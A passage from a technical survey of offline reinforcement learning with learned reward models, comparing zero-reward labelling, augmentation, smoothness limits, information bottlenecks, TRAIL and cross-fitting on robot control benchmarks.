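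Yu and colleagues derive several situations in which the trade should be worthwhile. If the two datasets have the same mixture of behaviour, f is the same everywhere, so the zeros scale all rewards down equally and leave the ranking of policies unchanged. If the labelled data is expert and the rest is poor, the zeros are nearly correct. If the unlabelled data is good and plentiful, the zeros are badly wrong, but J(π_data) rises. The method also suits long tasks, because the bound on sampling error grows with the square of the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), while reward bias grows only linearly.

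The analysis assumes a countable set of states and actions, each of which appears in the data. With joint angles or camera images, almost no state occurs twice. Then f is 1 for every labelled record and 0 for every unlabelled one, and the critic has to generalise across states to provide the averaging that makes the zeros harmless. Yu and colleagues argue that their analysis could extend to function approximation, with coverage of the feature space instead of every state, but they prove only the simpler case. The bound therefore cannot be used to predict which arm tasks could still be learned with a flat reward.

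The experiments use conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline algorithm that lowers the critic's value estimates for actions outside the data. The tasks are to make a one-legged robot hop, move a four-legged robot through a maze, and open and close a door and a drawer with a robot arm. The hopper and maze settings each have 10,000 labelled expert steps, which is about ten full episodes for the hopper. The "reward predictor" is a network trained on the labelled rewards. Hopper scores run from about 0 for random behaviour to about 100 for an expert, and scores on the other tasks are success rates in per cent.

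| Unlabelled data | Labelled data only | Zero labels | Reward predictor | True rewards on all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random behaviour | 77.1 | 78.6 | 67.6 | 86.1 |
| Hopper, middling behaviour | 77.1 | 64.4 | 51.7 | 64.6 |
| Maze, medium | 17.2 | 82.7 | 0.0 | 83.1 |
| Maze, large | 0.7 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 50.2 |
| Door and drawer, average of four tasks | 33.4 | 56.4 | 41.0 | 59.4 |

Zero labels scored higher than the reward predictor in every row, though the confidence intervals overlap on the door and drawer tasks. In the second row, the extra data lowered the score whatever its labels, to 64.6 even with the true rewards.

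Two of the other baselines, VICE and RCE, are more similar to ORIL because each trains a classifier with the unlabelled data as negative examples. Both scored 0 in the two mazes above, and they averaged 21.5% and 0.7% on the door and drawer tasks.

Yu and colleagues suspect that the reward predictors generalised poorly from so few labels, and a further test supports this. On the hopper with medium-quality unlabelled data, doubling the labelled expert steps from 10,000 to 20,000 raised the predictor's score from 51.7 to 96.7, close to the 99.2 from labelling every unlabelled step zero. They also note that a zero label can only underestimate a step's reward. A learned model may overestimate the reward of some steps, and training a policy to maximise reward will steer it towards them.

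The zeros were often false. On the door and drawer tasks, about 60% of the unlabelled data would have counted as successful. That average needs some unpacking, because the door and the drawer start closed in the episodes recorded for other tasks, so nearly all of those episodes "succeed" at closing them. On closing the door, where 99% of the unlabelled data would have counted as success, zero labels reached only 12.3% against 99.3% for the reward predictor. (True rewards reached 48.3%, so the labels were not the only difficulty.)

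Still, when the researchers varied the share of true successes among the unlabelled door and drawer data, the policies' average success rate was 21% with 5% successes, 54% with 50%, and 57% with 90%. The policies did better even though more successes were wrongly given zero reward, probably because a conservative learner stays near its data and so benefits from good behaviour there even when that behaviour is not rewarded.

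Giving unlabelled steps a reward of zero fails in recognisable cases. With 10,000 labelled steps of middling hopper behaviour and a million random unlabelled steps, the policy scored 9.9, against 28.7 with the labelled data alone. With random labelled data and only 10,000 unlabelled expert steps, it scored 10.0, against 71.9 with true rewards. Giving more weight to unlabelled steps whose actions the critic rates above the median labelled action raised the first score to 33.2 but barely changed the second, at 10.1.

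This doesn't justify the flat reward, because the labelled data in these experiments has true rewards. In the maze, only the goal has a reward of 1. The critic learns where the goal is from the labelled steps, and the unlabelled steps supply routes to it. ORIL's flat reward gives a 1 to every state of a demonstration, including those in which the hand is still empty. The work of Yu and colleagues supports assigning a reward of 0 to the logs but doesn't address assigning a reward of 1 to every demonstration state.

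### Good policies from rewards with no information

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) goes further and replaces the rewards on all the data. Li, Misra and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents, some with the true reward and others with zero everywhere, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true reward with its sign reversed. The table gives scores on D4RL walking and running tasks for ATAC, a strongly pessimistic algorithm, which estimates values low where the data gives little support.

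| Dataset | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, expert | 108.3 | 110.2 | 108.0 | 107.1 | 107.8 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On the first dataset, the agents did better with any of the wrong rewards than with the right one. This happens partly because a pessimistic algorithm, which treats anything outside its data as bad, favours actions that keep it inside the data for a long time, whatever the reward. Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem, maximising the given reward without leaving the states and actions that the data covers. If every policy that meets this constraint performs well,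 the choice of reward has little effect on performance.

The data has to meet that condition, which the paper calls a positive data bias. Hopper episodes end when the robot falls, so only good episodes are long. For the runs with wrong rewards, the researchers also removed the recorded steps in which the robot falls. Falling then takes the robot outside the data, so a pessimistic learner avoids it, and a hopper that stays upright and moves as it does in the data also moves forward. Expert data meets the condition differently, because a policy that stays within that data acts like the expert.

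The reward does matter when the condition fails. The medium-replay data comes from many different policies, so a policy can behave well or badly while staying close to the data. Diverse data is usually an advantage, but it makes the policy depend more on its reward. Half-cheetah episodes all last 1,000 steps, including the bad ones. On the medium-expert half-cheetah data, every policy trained on a wrong reward did worse than behavioural cloning.

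The results also vary with the algorithm. On the medium walker data, CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward and 2.0 with all rewards set to zero. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) is the most relevant algorithm to ORIL because it trains its policy by weighted copying of recorded actions, much like the softer version of CRR. With zero rewards, IQL came within four points of plain cloning on 11 of the 15 datasets. This fits the argument that weighted cloning becomes plain cloning when the critic rates all actions the same, since their weights are then equal. CRR itself was not tested.

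Tuning somewhat inflates all these scores. For each dataset and kind of reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four strengths of pessimism, kept the one with the best true score, and then reported results from new training runs. Someone with no rewards would have to try the policies out to make that choice.

There is little reason to expect the same effect in ORIL's experiments. The arm episodes all last 400 steps and the Control Suite episodes all last 1,000, so failures are no shorter than successes, and most of the arm episodes are failures. Li and colleagues did get good results with wrong rewards on several arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. On peg insertion, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with true rewards, 88% with zero rewards and 92% with negated rewards, compared with 58% for cloning. But they had changed the environment so that success ended the episode with a special signal,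 which the algorithm treats as staying at the goal for ever. They say the data would generally have no positive bias without that signal. The poor returns on Insertion and Slide fit this account, but the result on Box still does not.

### What a good policy says about its reward model

A memorised reward should do the most harm when the logs contain many different behaviours that all stay within the data, and only the reward separates the good from the bad. ORIL was designed for mixed logs of this kind. The harm should be smaller when the logs are mostly good, or when failed episodes end early and the learner is pessimistic enough to exploit this, but a reward model is also least needed in those cases.

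A high return is therefore weak evidence that the reward model behind it generalises. On Box, a trained reward model and the flat reward gave returns of 303 and 302, so nobody could tell from the policies which reward generalised. The difference would matter if someone used the reward model for another purpose. A memorising model would give 0 to successes in new logs from the same robot, and it would be equally useless for judging whether a new policy had done the task.

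Li and colleagues recommend training every offline algorithm on wrong rewards as well as on the true one, to separate what the reward contributes from what the data and the pessimism contribute. They turn this into a measure of the data's bias,

J* / (J* − J_worst),

where J* is the best achievable return and J_worst is the lowest true return among the policies trained on zero, random and negated rewards. Applied to the normalised scores above, with 100 as the best, it gives about 12 for the medium hopper data and 1.7 for the medium-expert half-cheetah data. In the hopper case, a good policy says almost nothing about the reward.

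For a reward model trained on demonstrations, the flat reward is a natural control to add to these, since it uses the same demonstrations without any learning. On Insertion, the regularised model beat the flat reward by 141 points, which is good evidence that the model had learned something the flat reward lacks. Without a control, a bad policy is as hard to interpret as a good one. On the hopper with middling logs, training with the true rewards gave 64.6, while training on the labelled data alone gave 77.1, so no improvement to a reward model would have fixed the shortfall.

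## What do data augmentation and limits on the reward model achieve?

Altering the training images makes individual demonstrations harder to recognise, and limiting the reward model's network makes it less able to single out particular states. Both measures hinder memorisation and have helped in most published tests, but nearly all of those tests used online methods, which keep collecting new episodes. Neither measure gives the network information about which details matter to the task. Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning (TRAIL) provides some of that information.

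### Altering the images

*Data augmentation* means training on randomly altered copies of the data. Żołna and colleagues altered every image used to train ORIL's reward model, but gave the model the original images when it labelled the data. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) had already used the same augmentation for GAIL. This augmentation randomly changes an image's brightness, contrast and colour saturation, crops and rotates the image, and adds noise. If there are several cameras, it also drops some of their images at random.

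Data augmentation makes memorising harder, as the Box task shows. Without alterations, a weighted sum of the 24,576 pixel values could separate any 161 of the task's 8,000 image pairs from the rest. Adding three altered copies of each pair gives 32,000 equations for the same 24,576 weights, so in general no weighted sum exactly separates an arbitrary choice of episodes from the rest. A deep network may still do so, but only by using some feature that survives the alterations.

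An alteration is safe only if it leaves the correct reward unchanged. Changing the colours is fine when the arm has to lift the only object in view, but if the task is to put a red block on a blue one, removing too much colour makes the blocks hard to tell apart. A crop can cut off the object. Mirroring the image is harmless for lifting, but not for a task with a left and a right bin. ORIL's reward model also receives the arm's joint readings, which would no longer match the image if only the image were mirrored.

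Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, compared GAIL with and without augmentation on a simulated arm that had to lift a banana-shaped object, using 50 demonstrations from a trained policy. The discriminator worked from images, but the policy being trained received low-dimensional readings so that any failure would be easier to trace to the reward. Without augmentation, the discriminator overfitted from the beginning and the policy did not learn. With altered images and dropout (random silencing of units, described below), GAIL learned to lift the object, though not to expert level. Because the comparison added both measures at once, it doesn't show how much each contributed. On a simulated walker, also with camera images, both versions came close to the expert, so images alone do not make overfitting harmful.

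Augmentation seems to have delayed the overfitting rather than prevented it. As training went on, the discriminator trained with augmentation still classified its training demonstrations as successes, but its output for held-out demonstrations fell. On a harder stacking task with 200 demonstrations, this discriminator began to overfit after 10 million steps.

Żołna, Reed and colleagues measured the effect of augmentation alone. They used a version of GAIL that ends an episode early when the discriminator's output stays high for ten steps, so that fewer successes enter the training data as bad examples. On a block-lifting task with a maximum return of 200, the best return in the first 12 hours of training was about 165 with augmentation and 115 without. When they added two irrelevant blocks, the figures were 30 and 5, so augmentation helped but did not solve the harder task.

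There is no equivalent offline comparison, since every reward model in ORIL's tests used both augmentation and a data split.

### States without images

Image augmentation relies on many different images showing the same situation, whereas different joint angles usually mean a different situation. If an arm reaches out half a metre, turning its shoulder by five degrees moves the hand by more than four centimetres, and the basket in ORIL's arm tasks is only 20 centimetres wide. Scaling the joint velocities of a running robot changes how fast it runs. Adding small random noise is safer, but too little leaves the demonstrations easy to tell apart from nearby logs, and too much mixes good states with bad ones.

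Several methods of altering the data don't require images. *Mixup* blends a demonstration state x with a logged state x′. It draws a random number ε between 0 and 1 and trains the model to output ε for the input εx + (1 − ε)x′. This works for any list of numbers, but it assumes that a state halfway between a good and a bad one is half as good, which is doubtful for a peg halfway between the inside of a hole and the table beside it. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) used mixup on a classifier trained from a few images of the finished task, and found that the reward became smoother and easier to learn from. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023) combined mixup with random crops, shifts and a smoothness limit on physical robots.

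Two papers change the data in other ways. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) adds noise to the policy's actions before passing them to the discriminator. The noise shrinks across each batch, so every batch contains both clumsy and nearly perfect actions. ORIL's reward model has no action input, so this method would not transfer directly. *SD2AIL* (2025) generates artificial demonstrations with a diffusion model and adds them to the real ones, but the diffusion model learns from the same few demonstrations and may repeat their peculiarities.

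Żołna and colleagues describe no alteration of this kind for ORIL's Control Suite tasks, which have no images. Their policies still performed about as well when only a tenth of the good episodes were used as demonstrations as when all of them were. Żołna and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward model generalised. The result may also reflect the quality of the logs, since cloning all the data already worked fairly well on most of these tasks.

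### Limiting how sharply the output can change

To memorise, a network has to output nearly 1 at a demonstration state and nearly 0 at a good logged state close by. A limit on how fast the output can change rules this out. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, tested two such limits among others. *Spectral normalisation* divides each layer's weights by the most that the layer can stretch its input. Writing f(s) for the network's raw output, before the final step that squeezes it between 0 and 1, this gives

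|f(s₁) − f(s₂)| ≤ ‖s₁ − s₂‖.

The squeezing function has a slope of at most 1/4, so two states at a distance of 0.1 can differ in reward by at most 0.025. Going from 0.99 to 0.01 takes a distance of at least 9.2. A *gradient penalty* discourages sharp changes without forbidding them, by adding

λ ( ‖∇f(x̂)‖ − k )²

to the loss, where x̂ is a random point between a demonstration state and a state from the other set, λ sets the strength, and k is the preferred slope, usually 0 or 1.

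Both methods assume that states close together deserve similar rewards, so they rely on the distance between states being meaningful. Recording an angle in degrees instead of radians makes the same movement about 57 times as long. This may be why, in some of the environments Orsini and colleagues tested, a regulariser's effect depended strongly on how the inputs were scaled.

The assumption is even weaker for images. Brightening every value in a 64-by-64 colour image by 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes the image by a distance of 5.5. Moving a four-by-four-pixel object that differs from its background by 0.5 changes it by only 4.9. A smoothness limit therefore lets the network's output change more in response to the lighting than to the object's movement. Żołna, Reed and colleagues warn that strong regularisation can make a network rely more on irrelevant features when these are easier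 to use. In their tests, spectral normalisation improved GAIL slightly, but GAIL still failed when there were extra blocks on the table.

Other limits are less direct. A smaller network can draw fewer separate regions around individual states, but using one assumes that the right reward is simple enough for it to represent. *Dropout* sets a random share of a network's inputs or internal values to zero at each training step, so the network cannot depend on any single one. It assumes that several inputs carry the evidence of success, which is false if only one fingertip sensor shows whether the hand holds the object. *Weight decay* pulls the weights towards zero throughout training. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, argue that dropout, weight decay and augmentation all work partly by making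 the reward smoother. For instance, if dropout removes a share r of the values, the most that a layer can stretch its input is 1 − r times what it was without dropout.

Żołna, Reed and colleagues also tried an extreme form of the small network, in which they froze an image network with random weights and trained only a tiny discriminator on top of it. With the extra blocks on the table, this beat behaviour cloning once they added early stopping, but did worse than TRAIL. Random features apparently make irrelevant details harder for the discriminator to pick out.

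### Limiting the information that reaches the classifier

Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, limit how much the classifier can know about a state. An encoder turns each state into a noisy code z, and the discriminator receives only z. Training keeps the average information in the code below a chosen amount:

E[ KL( E(z | s) ‖ r(z) ) ] ≤ I_c,

where E(z | s) is the distribution of codes for state s, r(z) is a fixed bell curve, and KL measures how far the first departs from the second. If codes for different states all look like draws from r, they carry no information. During training, the method adjusts the amount of noise to keep the average near the limit.

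Telling two equally common classes apart without error takes one bit, so a limit below one bit makes a perfect score impossible. With half a bit, the classifier must put at least 11% of the states on the wrong side. The limit does not determine which states those are, so a network that recognises the individual demonstration states but gives the wrong answer 11% of the time also stays within half a bit. The limit therefore guarantees a less extreme reward but not one that generalises. Any further benefit depends on it being easier for the encoder to learn similar codes for similar states.

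It worked well in practice with very little data. Peng and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to copy motions, each from a single recorded clip of about 100 states, without using images. The table gives the average joint rotation error in radians, so lower is better.

| Motion | GAIL | Noise on inputs | Gradient penalty | Bottleneck | Bottleneck and gradient penalty | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
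| Backflip | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Cartwheel | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Dance | 1.31 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Run | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Spin kick | 1.07 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Adding fixed noise to the inputs was unreliable and made two of the five motions worse. The gradient penalty helped on all five. For running, which plain GAIL already copied fairly well, the choice of method made little difference.

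These policies trained alongside their discriminators, whereas a second experiment froze the reward, which makes it closer to ORIL. Peng and colleagues learned a reward with AIRL, a relative of GAIL, in a maze with two inner walls, and then trained a new policy on that reward in a mirrored copy of the maze. The new policy's return was −0.2 with plain AIRL, −0.1 with a gradient penalty, 74 with the bottleneck and 157 with both, compared with 153 for the expert. The gradient penalty alone had been enough in a simpler maze. Unlike a policy trained on fixed logs, though, the new policy could explore the mirrored maze.

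### Which limit works best?

Orsini and colleagues ran by far the largest comparison, training more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks. The agents controlled walking robots or a simulated five-fingered hand, with states made of numbers rather than images. Each task had 11 demonstrations, with only every twentieth step kept. They drew all the settings at random and measured the 95th percentile of performance for each regulariser, which is roughly what someone would get by trying 13 random settings and keeping the best.

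Spectral normalisation did best overall, with the gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay close behind and about equal. Dropout and weight decay are standard in supervised learning, but the researchers had not seen anyone use them in this kind of imitation learning. Both methods needed unusually strong settings. Dropout worked best when it removed half of the inputs and three quarters of the internal values. Discriminators with a single hidden layer gave the best results on all tasks.

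On the four easiest tasks, regularisation brought little or no improvement. This seems to contradict Blondé and colleagues, who found that GAIL with a replay store of past episodes learned nothing on some of the same robots unless they limited how sharply the reward could change. The learning rate may explain part of the disagreement. Without a regulariser, Orsini and colleagues got their best results when the discriminator learned 100 to 300 times more slowly than the policy, and they suspect that slow learning itself acts as a regulariser. A slower discriminator memorises less before new episodes arrive. With fixed logs, no new episodes arrive, so a low learning rate would only delay memorisation unless training also stops early.

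In the same study, demonstrations recorded by people needed more regularisation, smaller networks and slower learning than demonstrations from trained agents on the door and hammer tasks. Orsini and colleagues suggest that human peculiarities are easier to overfit. ORIL's demonstrations came from trained agents, so its experiments may understate the problem for human demonstrations. The study also found that using demonstrations to train the policy significantly hurt performance on the simulated humanoid, even with only one demonstration step for every 256 of the agent's own steps. They suspect that an overfitted discriminator gives the demonstration steps too high a reward. ORIL could have the same problem because it also trains its critic on demonstrations labelled by the reward model.

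There is a theoretical reason to expect smoothness to help offline too. Blondé and colleagues prove that if the reward, the robot's dynamics and the policy all change gradually, the critic's values also change gradually under certain conditions, and that without such a limit small variations can compound over time. The proof does not depend on where the reward comes from, but it only concerns the critic's stability, so a smooth reward can still be wrong.

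### Pulling the output towards an estimated ratio

A 2026 method says what the output should be instead of only limiting it. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* adds this penalty to the discriminator's loss:

λ · E[ ( d(s, a) − p_E(s, a) / (p_E(s, a) + p_U(s, a)) )² ],

where d is the discriminator's output and p_E and p_U are estimated densities in the demonstrations and the logs. The target is the ideal output for unlimited data, extended to actions. To estimate each density, the researchers fit a mixture of bell curves to the states and multiply by the probability of the action under a policy cloned from the same set. A mixture with few curves cannot enclose single states, so a good logged state near the demonstrations should get a target well above 0.

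The strength λ stays at 1 for the first 10,000 steps and then declines, because the researchers expect rough estimates to help most early in training. In the Cheetah Run example, a strength of 1 would not be enough to make the memorising model score worse than the ideal one. Memorising lowers the ordinary loss by 0.53, but if the estimated ratio were exactly right, giving 0 to the 57 good logged episodes would add a penalty of only about 0.13. The strength would have to be about 4 to outweigh that reduction. The penalty may still steer training towards a better solution early on, even though the memorising solution still has the lower total loss.

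The cleanest test added the penalty to an existing method on D4RL's walking robots, with 10,000 expert steps.

| Robot | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 82.5 | 88.0 |
| Half-cheetah | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| Walker | 73.9 | 78.4 |
| Ant | 66.8 | 71.4 |

The gains are consistent, between 3 and 6 points on a scale where 100 is expert performance. The discriminator's output, d, gives each example a weight of d/(1 − d) in behaviour cloning. There is no critic, and the discriminator is not a reward model in ORIL's sense, so nobody knows how much the penalty would help a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

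The paper also reports larger gains over other methods when noise disturbs the robot's state, but much of the improvement comes from the extra data. At the highest noise level and with the same penalty, the hopper scored 62.2 with all the supplementary logs and 12.6 with only the best-quality ones.

The target is only as good as the two density estimates. The researchers assume that the logs give fairly even coverage of the states that experts do not visit. Even with perfect estimates, the target would still depend on irrelevant cues such as different lighting, because the true ratio depends on them.

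### TRAIL: making the start of an episode uninformative

Żołna, Reed and colleagues saw the limits of general measures in the lifting task with two extra blocks. Their GAIL discriminator reached perfect accuracy by memorising the blocks' 100 starting positions in the demonstrations. They argue that no general limit can prevent this without doing damage, because the discriminator needs a block's position to determine whether the arm has lifted it. It should ignore only the positions of the irrelevant blocks.

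TRAIL conveys this with two extra sets of example states, one from the demonstrations and one from the agent's episodes, chosen so that they differ only in irrelevant features. These are usually the first frames of each episode, before the expert or the agent has done anything. Frames recorded while the robot moved at random in both settings worked about as well.

The discriminator trains normally on all the data. At each update, TRAIL also measures the discriminator's accuracy on the two extra sets. If the accuracy is at least one half, TRAIL adds the same loss on those sets with the sign reversed, which pushes the output down on early demonstration frames and up on early agent frames. Otherwise, the extra term is zero. This stops the discriminator from relying on whatever feature revealed the source of the early frames, such as a block's starting position. That position remains visible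 for much of the episode, so the discriminator should stop relying on it in later frames too.

The experiments used simulated robot arms and 100 human demonstrations per task. TRAIL matched the demonstrators on lifting, stacking blocks, stacking a banana and insertion. Plain GAIL failed, while GAIL with early stopping did worse than TRAIL on all four tasks and failed completely on insertion. TRAIL also coped when the gripper had a different colour in the demonstrations, but this difference hurt GAIL with early stopping despite the colour augmentation.

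To check that block positions were the cause, the researchers started the agent's training episodes from positions taken from the demonstrations, so that the discriminator could no longer use them to distinguish the agent from the expert. GAIL with early stopping then performed much better. They also recorded 25 extra demonstrations. GAIL's discriminator gave the training demonstrations values close to 1 and the new ones values below 0.5, while TRAIL's gave similar values to both.

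TRAIL still needed augmentation on lifting with extra blocks, where its best early return was about 180 with augmentation and 10 without. This is probably because the reversed loss acts only on early frames, so without augmentation a network could satisfy it and still memorise the details of later frames. On plain lifting, TRAIL did not need augmentation, with returns of about 155 with it and 165 without.

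### TRAIL with fixed logs

Żołna and colleagues adapted the method to ORIL, using the first 10 observations of every episode. The reward model minimises

L_all − 1{ R̄_E > R̄_U } · L_early.

L_all is the usual cross-entropy loss over all states, and L_early is the same loss over the early observations only. R̄_E and R̄_U are the model's average outputs on the early observations of the demonstrations and of the logs. The factor in the middle is 1 when the demonstrations have the higher average and 0 otherwise. If the averages are 0.7 and 0.2, subtracting L_early pushes the first down and the second up until they meet. The factor is needed because L_early has no upper limit, so without it the model could keep lowering its total loss indefinitely by getting the early observations more wrong.

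L_all still pushes the early observations apart, but only weakly. They make up 10 of the 400 steps in an arm episode, so each counts 40 times as much in L_early as in L_all. The reversed push from L_early therefore outweighs the push from L_all whenever L_early is switched on.

Results on the four arm tasks were mixed. The first model in the table is the regularised reward model from the flat-reward comparison, and the second adds TRAIL.

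| Task | General regularisation only | With TRAIL | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 303 | 295 | −8 |
| Insertion | 241 | 266 | +25 |
| Slide | 173 | 224 | +51 |
| Stack Banana | 232 | 178 | −54 |

TRAIL helped on Insertion and Slide, where the flat reward had done the most harm, but it added less than 4 points on average over the four tasks. On Stack Banana, its return was lower than that of the flat reward or of cloning all the data, although TRAIL's return varied more between training runs there than on the other tasks.

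Żołna and colleagues do not explain the drop. Online TRAIL had solved a banana-stacking task, so the fixed data may be the cause. ORIL's demonstrations are episodes in which the task was solved for at least half of the episode, and such episodes probably start more often with the banana within easy reach. If so, the early observations do contain some information about success, and TRAIL would penalize the model for using the banana's position, which the model needs later in the episode. Comparing the starting positions in the two sets would test this.

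TRAIL also cannot remove a cue that appears only after the arm starts to move, such as an operator's habit of slowing down before a grasp. Removing such a cue would require finding other pairs of states that differ in the cue but not in progress on the task.

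## Which data should train the reward model, and which should it label?

Augmentation, smoothness limits and TRAIL all change how the reward model trains. In the simplest version of the method, the model then labels the same logs it trained on. This is the worst choice of data to label, because the model gives these logs the zero reward it was trained to give them, whether they are good or bad.

Holding logs out of training makes it possible for the reward model to label them well but doesn't guarantee it. Training gives the model no target for these logs, so a log of good behaviour can get a high reward if the model has learned the task, but gets a low reward if the model has memorised the demonstrations.

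Statisticians call the general technique cross-fitting: fit a model on part of the data, and apply it only to the rest. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026), a paper on offline reinforcement learning with hidden actions, includes a short proof of why this helps. Once the model has been fitted outside a fold (one part of the data), it is a fixed function that is independent of the observations in that fold. If g is the model's error and the fold has n observations, then

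(average of g over the fold) − (expected g on new data)

has mean 0 and a variance of at most E[g²]/n. For a reward model, this means that the average reward on held-back good logs is an unbiased estimate of what new good logs would get, while the average on training logs tends to be too low. The proof puts no limit on the size of g, so a bad model stays bad. It also needs independent observations, so whole episodes have to stay together: a model that has trained on one state has in effect seen its neighbours.

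### Halving the logs

Żołna and colleagues split the logs in half. At each update, the reward model trains on the demonstrations and the first half. The critic and the policy then train on batches from the demonstrations and both halves, using the reward model's outputs as rewards, so the policy still learns from all the data. The researchers tried a few alternatives and found this split sufficient to prevent overconfident rewards.

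Much of the data is still *in-sample*, meaning that the reward model labels states it trained on. This includes the first half of the logs, where training pushed the model's output towards 0, and all the demonstrations, where training pushed it towards 1. The demonstrations may have a disproportionate effect, because the algorithm draws a separate batch of them for the critic at each update. If all three batches are the same size, a third of the critic's data comes from demonstrations, even though they make up only 3 of the 300 episodes in Cheetah Run.

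ORIL's tests always combined the split with augmentation, so nobody knows how much the split contributed. Żołna and colleagues had the true rewards, so they could have compared the model's average output on successful episodes in the two halves. A large gap would have shown that the split had an effect.

The reward model need not train on exactly half of the logs. Training on a tenth would leave nine tenths to label out of sample. That tenth would still contain almost 800 episodes in the arm tasks, but only about 30 in Cheetah Run, of which perhaps 24 are bad. The reward model could then give a high reward to a kind of bad running missing from those 24.

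### Time-guided labels and cross-labelling

Konyushkova and colleagues changed both the labels and the split. Their *time-guided reward* (TGR) gives every demonstration state a label of 0 up to a time t₀ and 1 after it, while logged states all get 0. The loss has three parts:

L(R) = E[ −log(1 − R(s)) ] over demonstration states up to t₀
+ E[ −log R(s) ] over demonstration states after t₀
+ E[ −log(1 − R(s)) ] over logged states.

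The derivation used for ORIL's loss gives the ideal output for unlimited data,

R(s) = p₊(s) / (p₊(s) + p₋(s) + p_U(s)),

where p₊ and p₋ are the densities of state s in the late and early parts of the demonstrations. An opening state, with the hand still empty, never occurs in the late part, so its reward is 0. Under ORIL's loss it would be about one half.

All demonstrations share the same t₀, which causes new errors. With t₀ = 150, a demonstration solved at step 200 has 50 states wrongly labelled 1, down from 200 under flat labels. But a demonstration solved at step 100 ends at step 120, before t₀, so all its labels are 0, including those for the success itself. The method also needs some annotation, because the researchers chose t₀ using 59 to 101 logged episodes per task with every step labelled.

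A refined version, TGR-i, tries to repair the labels by *cross-labelling*:

1. Split the demonstrations at random into two parts, and do the same with the logs. Half A gets one part of each, and half B gets the rest.
2. Train one reward model on A and another on B, using the time-guided labels.
3. Label every state in B with the model from A, and every state in A with the model from B. These outputs, which can be any number between 0 and 1, replace the old labels.
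4. Train a new pair of models on the new labels, exchange labels again, and repeat.

From the second pair onwards, the loss for the model on half A is

L(R_A) = E[ −q(s) log R_A(s) − (1 − q(s)) log(1 − R_A(s)) ] over all states in A,

where q(s) is the label from the previous model for B. The lowest value comes from setting R_A(s) = q(s). A network that memorises its training labels now reproduces the other model's outputs, where an ORIL model would reproduce its zeros.

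Whether this helps depends on the first pair of models. If both learned the task and each gives 0.84 to good states in the other half, as in the Cheetah Run calculation, demonstrations and good logs have the same label, so telling them apart would not lower the next network's loss. If both memorised their demonstrations instead, each gives nearly 0 to everything in the other half, including the demonstrations. The next pair would then train only on labels near 0, and because later rounds never return to the original labels, the information about which episodes were demonstrations would be lost.

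Konyushkova and colleagues stress that disjoint halves keep each model from overfitting to the existing labels of data that it will relabel to train new models. Strictly, that separation lasts for one exchange. The first model for B trains on B's own zeros and then labels A. The second model for A learns from those labels, so when it labels B, some effect of B's zeros can return.

The experiments used far more demonstrations than most of the Control Suite tasks: 181 for Box, 199 for Insertion, 206 for Slide and 371 for Stack Banana. Each model in a pair therefore had roughly 90 to 185. Reward training could use only half of the roughly 8,000 episodes per task, but the policy's training data included episodes outside that half. TGR-i was among the best methods on all four tasks and in several cases came close to the performance achieved with the true rewards, whereas cloning the demonstrations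 reached between a third and two thirds of that level.

The extra rounds mostly helped the weaker settings. The researchers trained policies with six settings of the reward model and followed them through the rounds. The best policies changed little, while the spread between settings narrowed. A narrower spread is useful to someone who has no true rewards and so cannot easily tell which setting is best. The results are weaker evidence for using disjoint halves, since the researchers did not compare against a model that relabels its own training data. They left combining the refinement with ORIL's loss to future work.

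Konyushkova and colleagues also tested a more laborious remedy, in which every step of the demonstrations gets a true label and the logs get zeros. With only 16 to 47 demonstrations labelled this way, policies did about as well as with TGR-i. The researchers conclude that step-by-step labels are unnecessary with 200 to 300 demonstrations but could help with only 20 to 50. Someone with three demonstrations of an arm task would need very little time to mark the moment of success in each.

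### Three demonstrations and 297 logs

The Cheetah Run data shows the drawbacks of each split. Running has no moment of success, so t₀ has no natural value in this task, but the division into halves also works with flat labels.

ORIL's split puts 148 logs into reward training and leaves 149 out. Of the 57 good logs, about 28 train the model as zeros and about 29 escape. Suppose that the model outputs 0 on the 28, 1 on the demonstrations, and the ideal 0.84 on the 29. If the critic draws all recorded steps equally often, its average reward in the good region is

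(3 × 1 + 28 × 0 + 29 × 0.84) / 60 ≈ 0.46,

compared with 0.05 under the flat reward. The standard deviation is 0.43, roughly equal to the average, where under the flat reward it was more than four times as large. This is optimistic, because a network that outputs 0 on 28 good logs is unlikely to output 0.84 on 29 others that show the same running. But even an output of 0.3 on the 29 would raise the average to 0.20.

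The split doesn't reduce the incentive to memorise. Good logs still make up 19% of the training half, so the ideal model still has a loss of 0.53, while the memorising model has a loss of 0. If anything, memorising gets easier, because the network has to separate the demonstrations from only 28,000 good logged states instead of 57,000.

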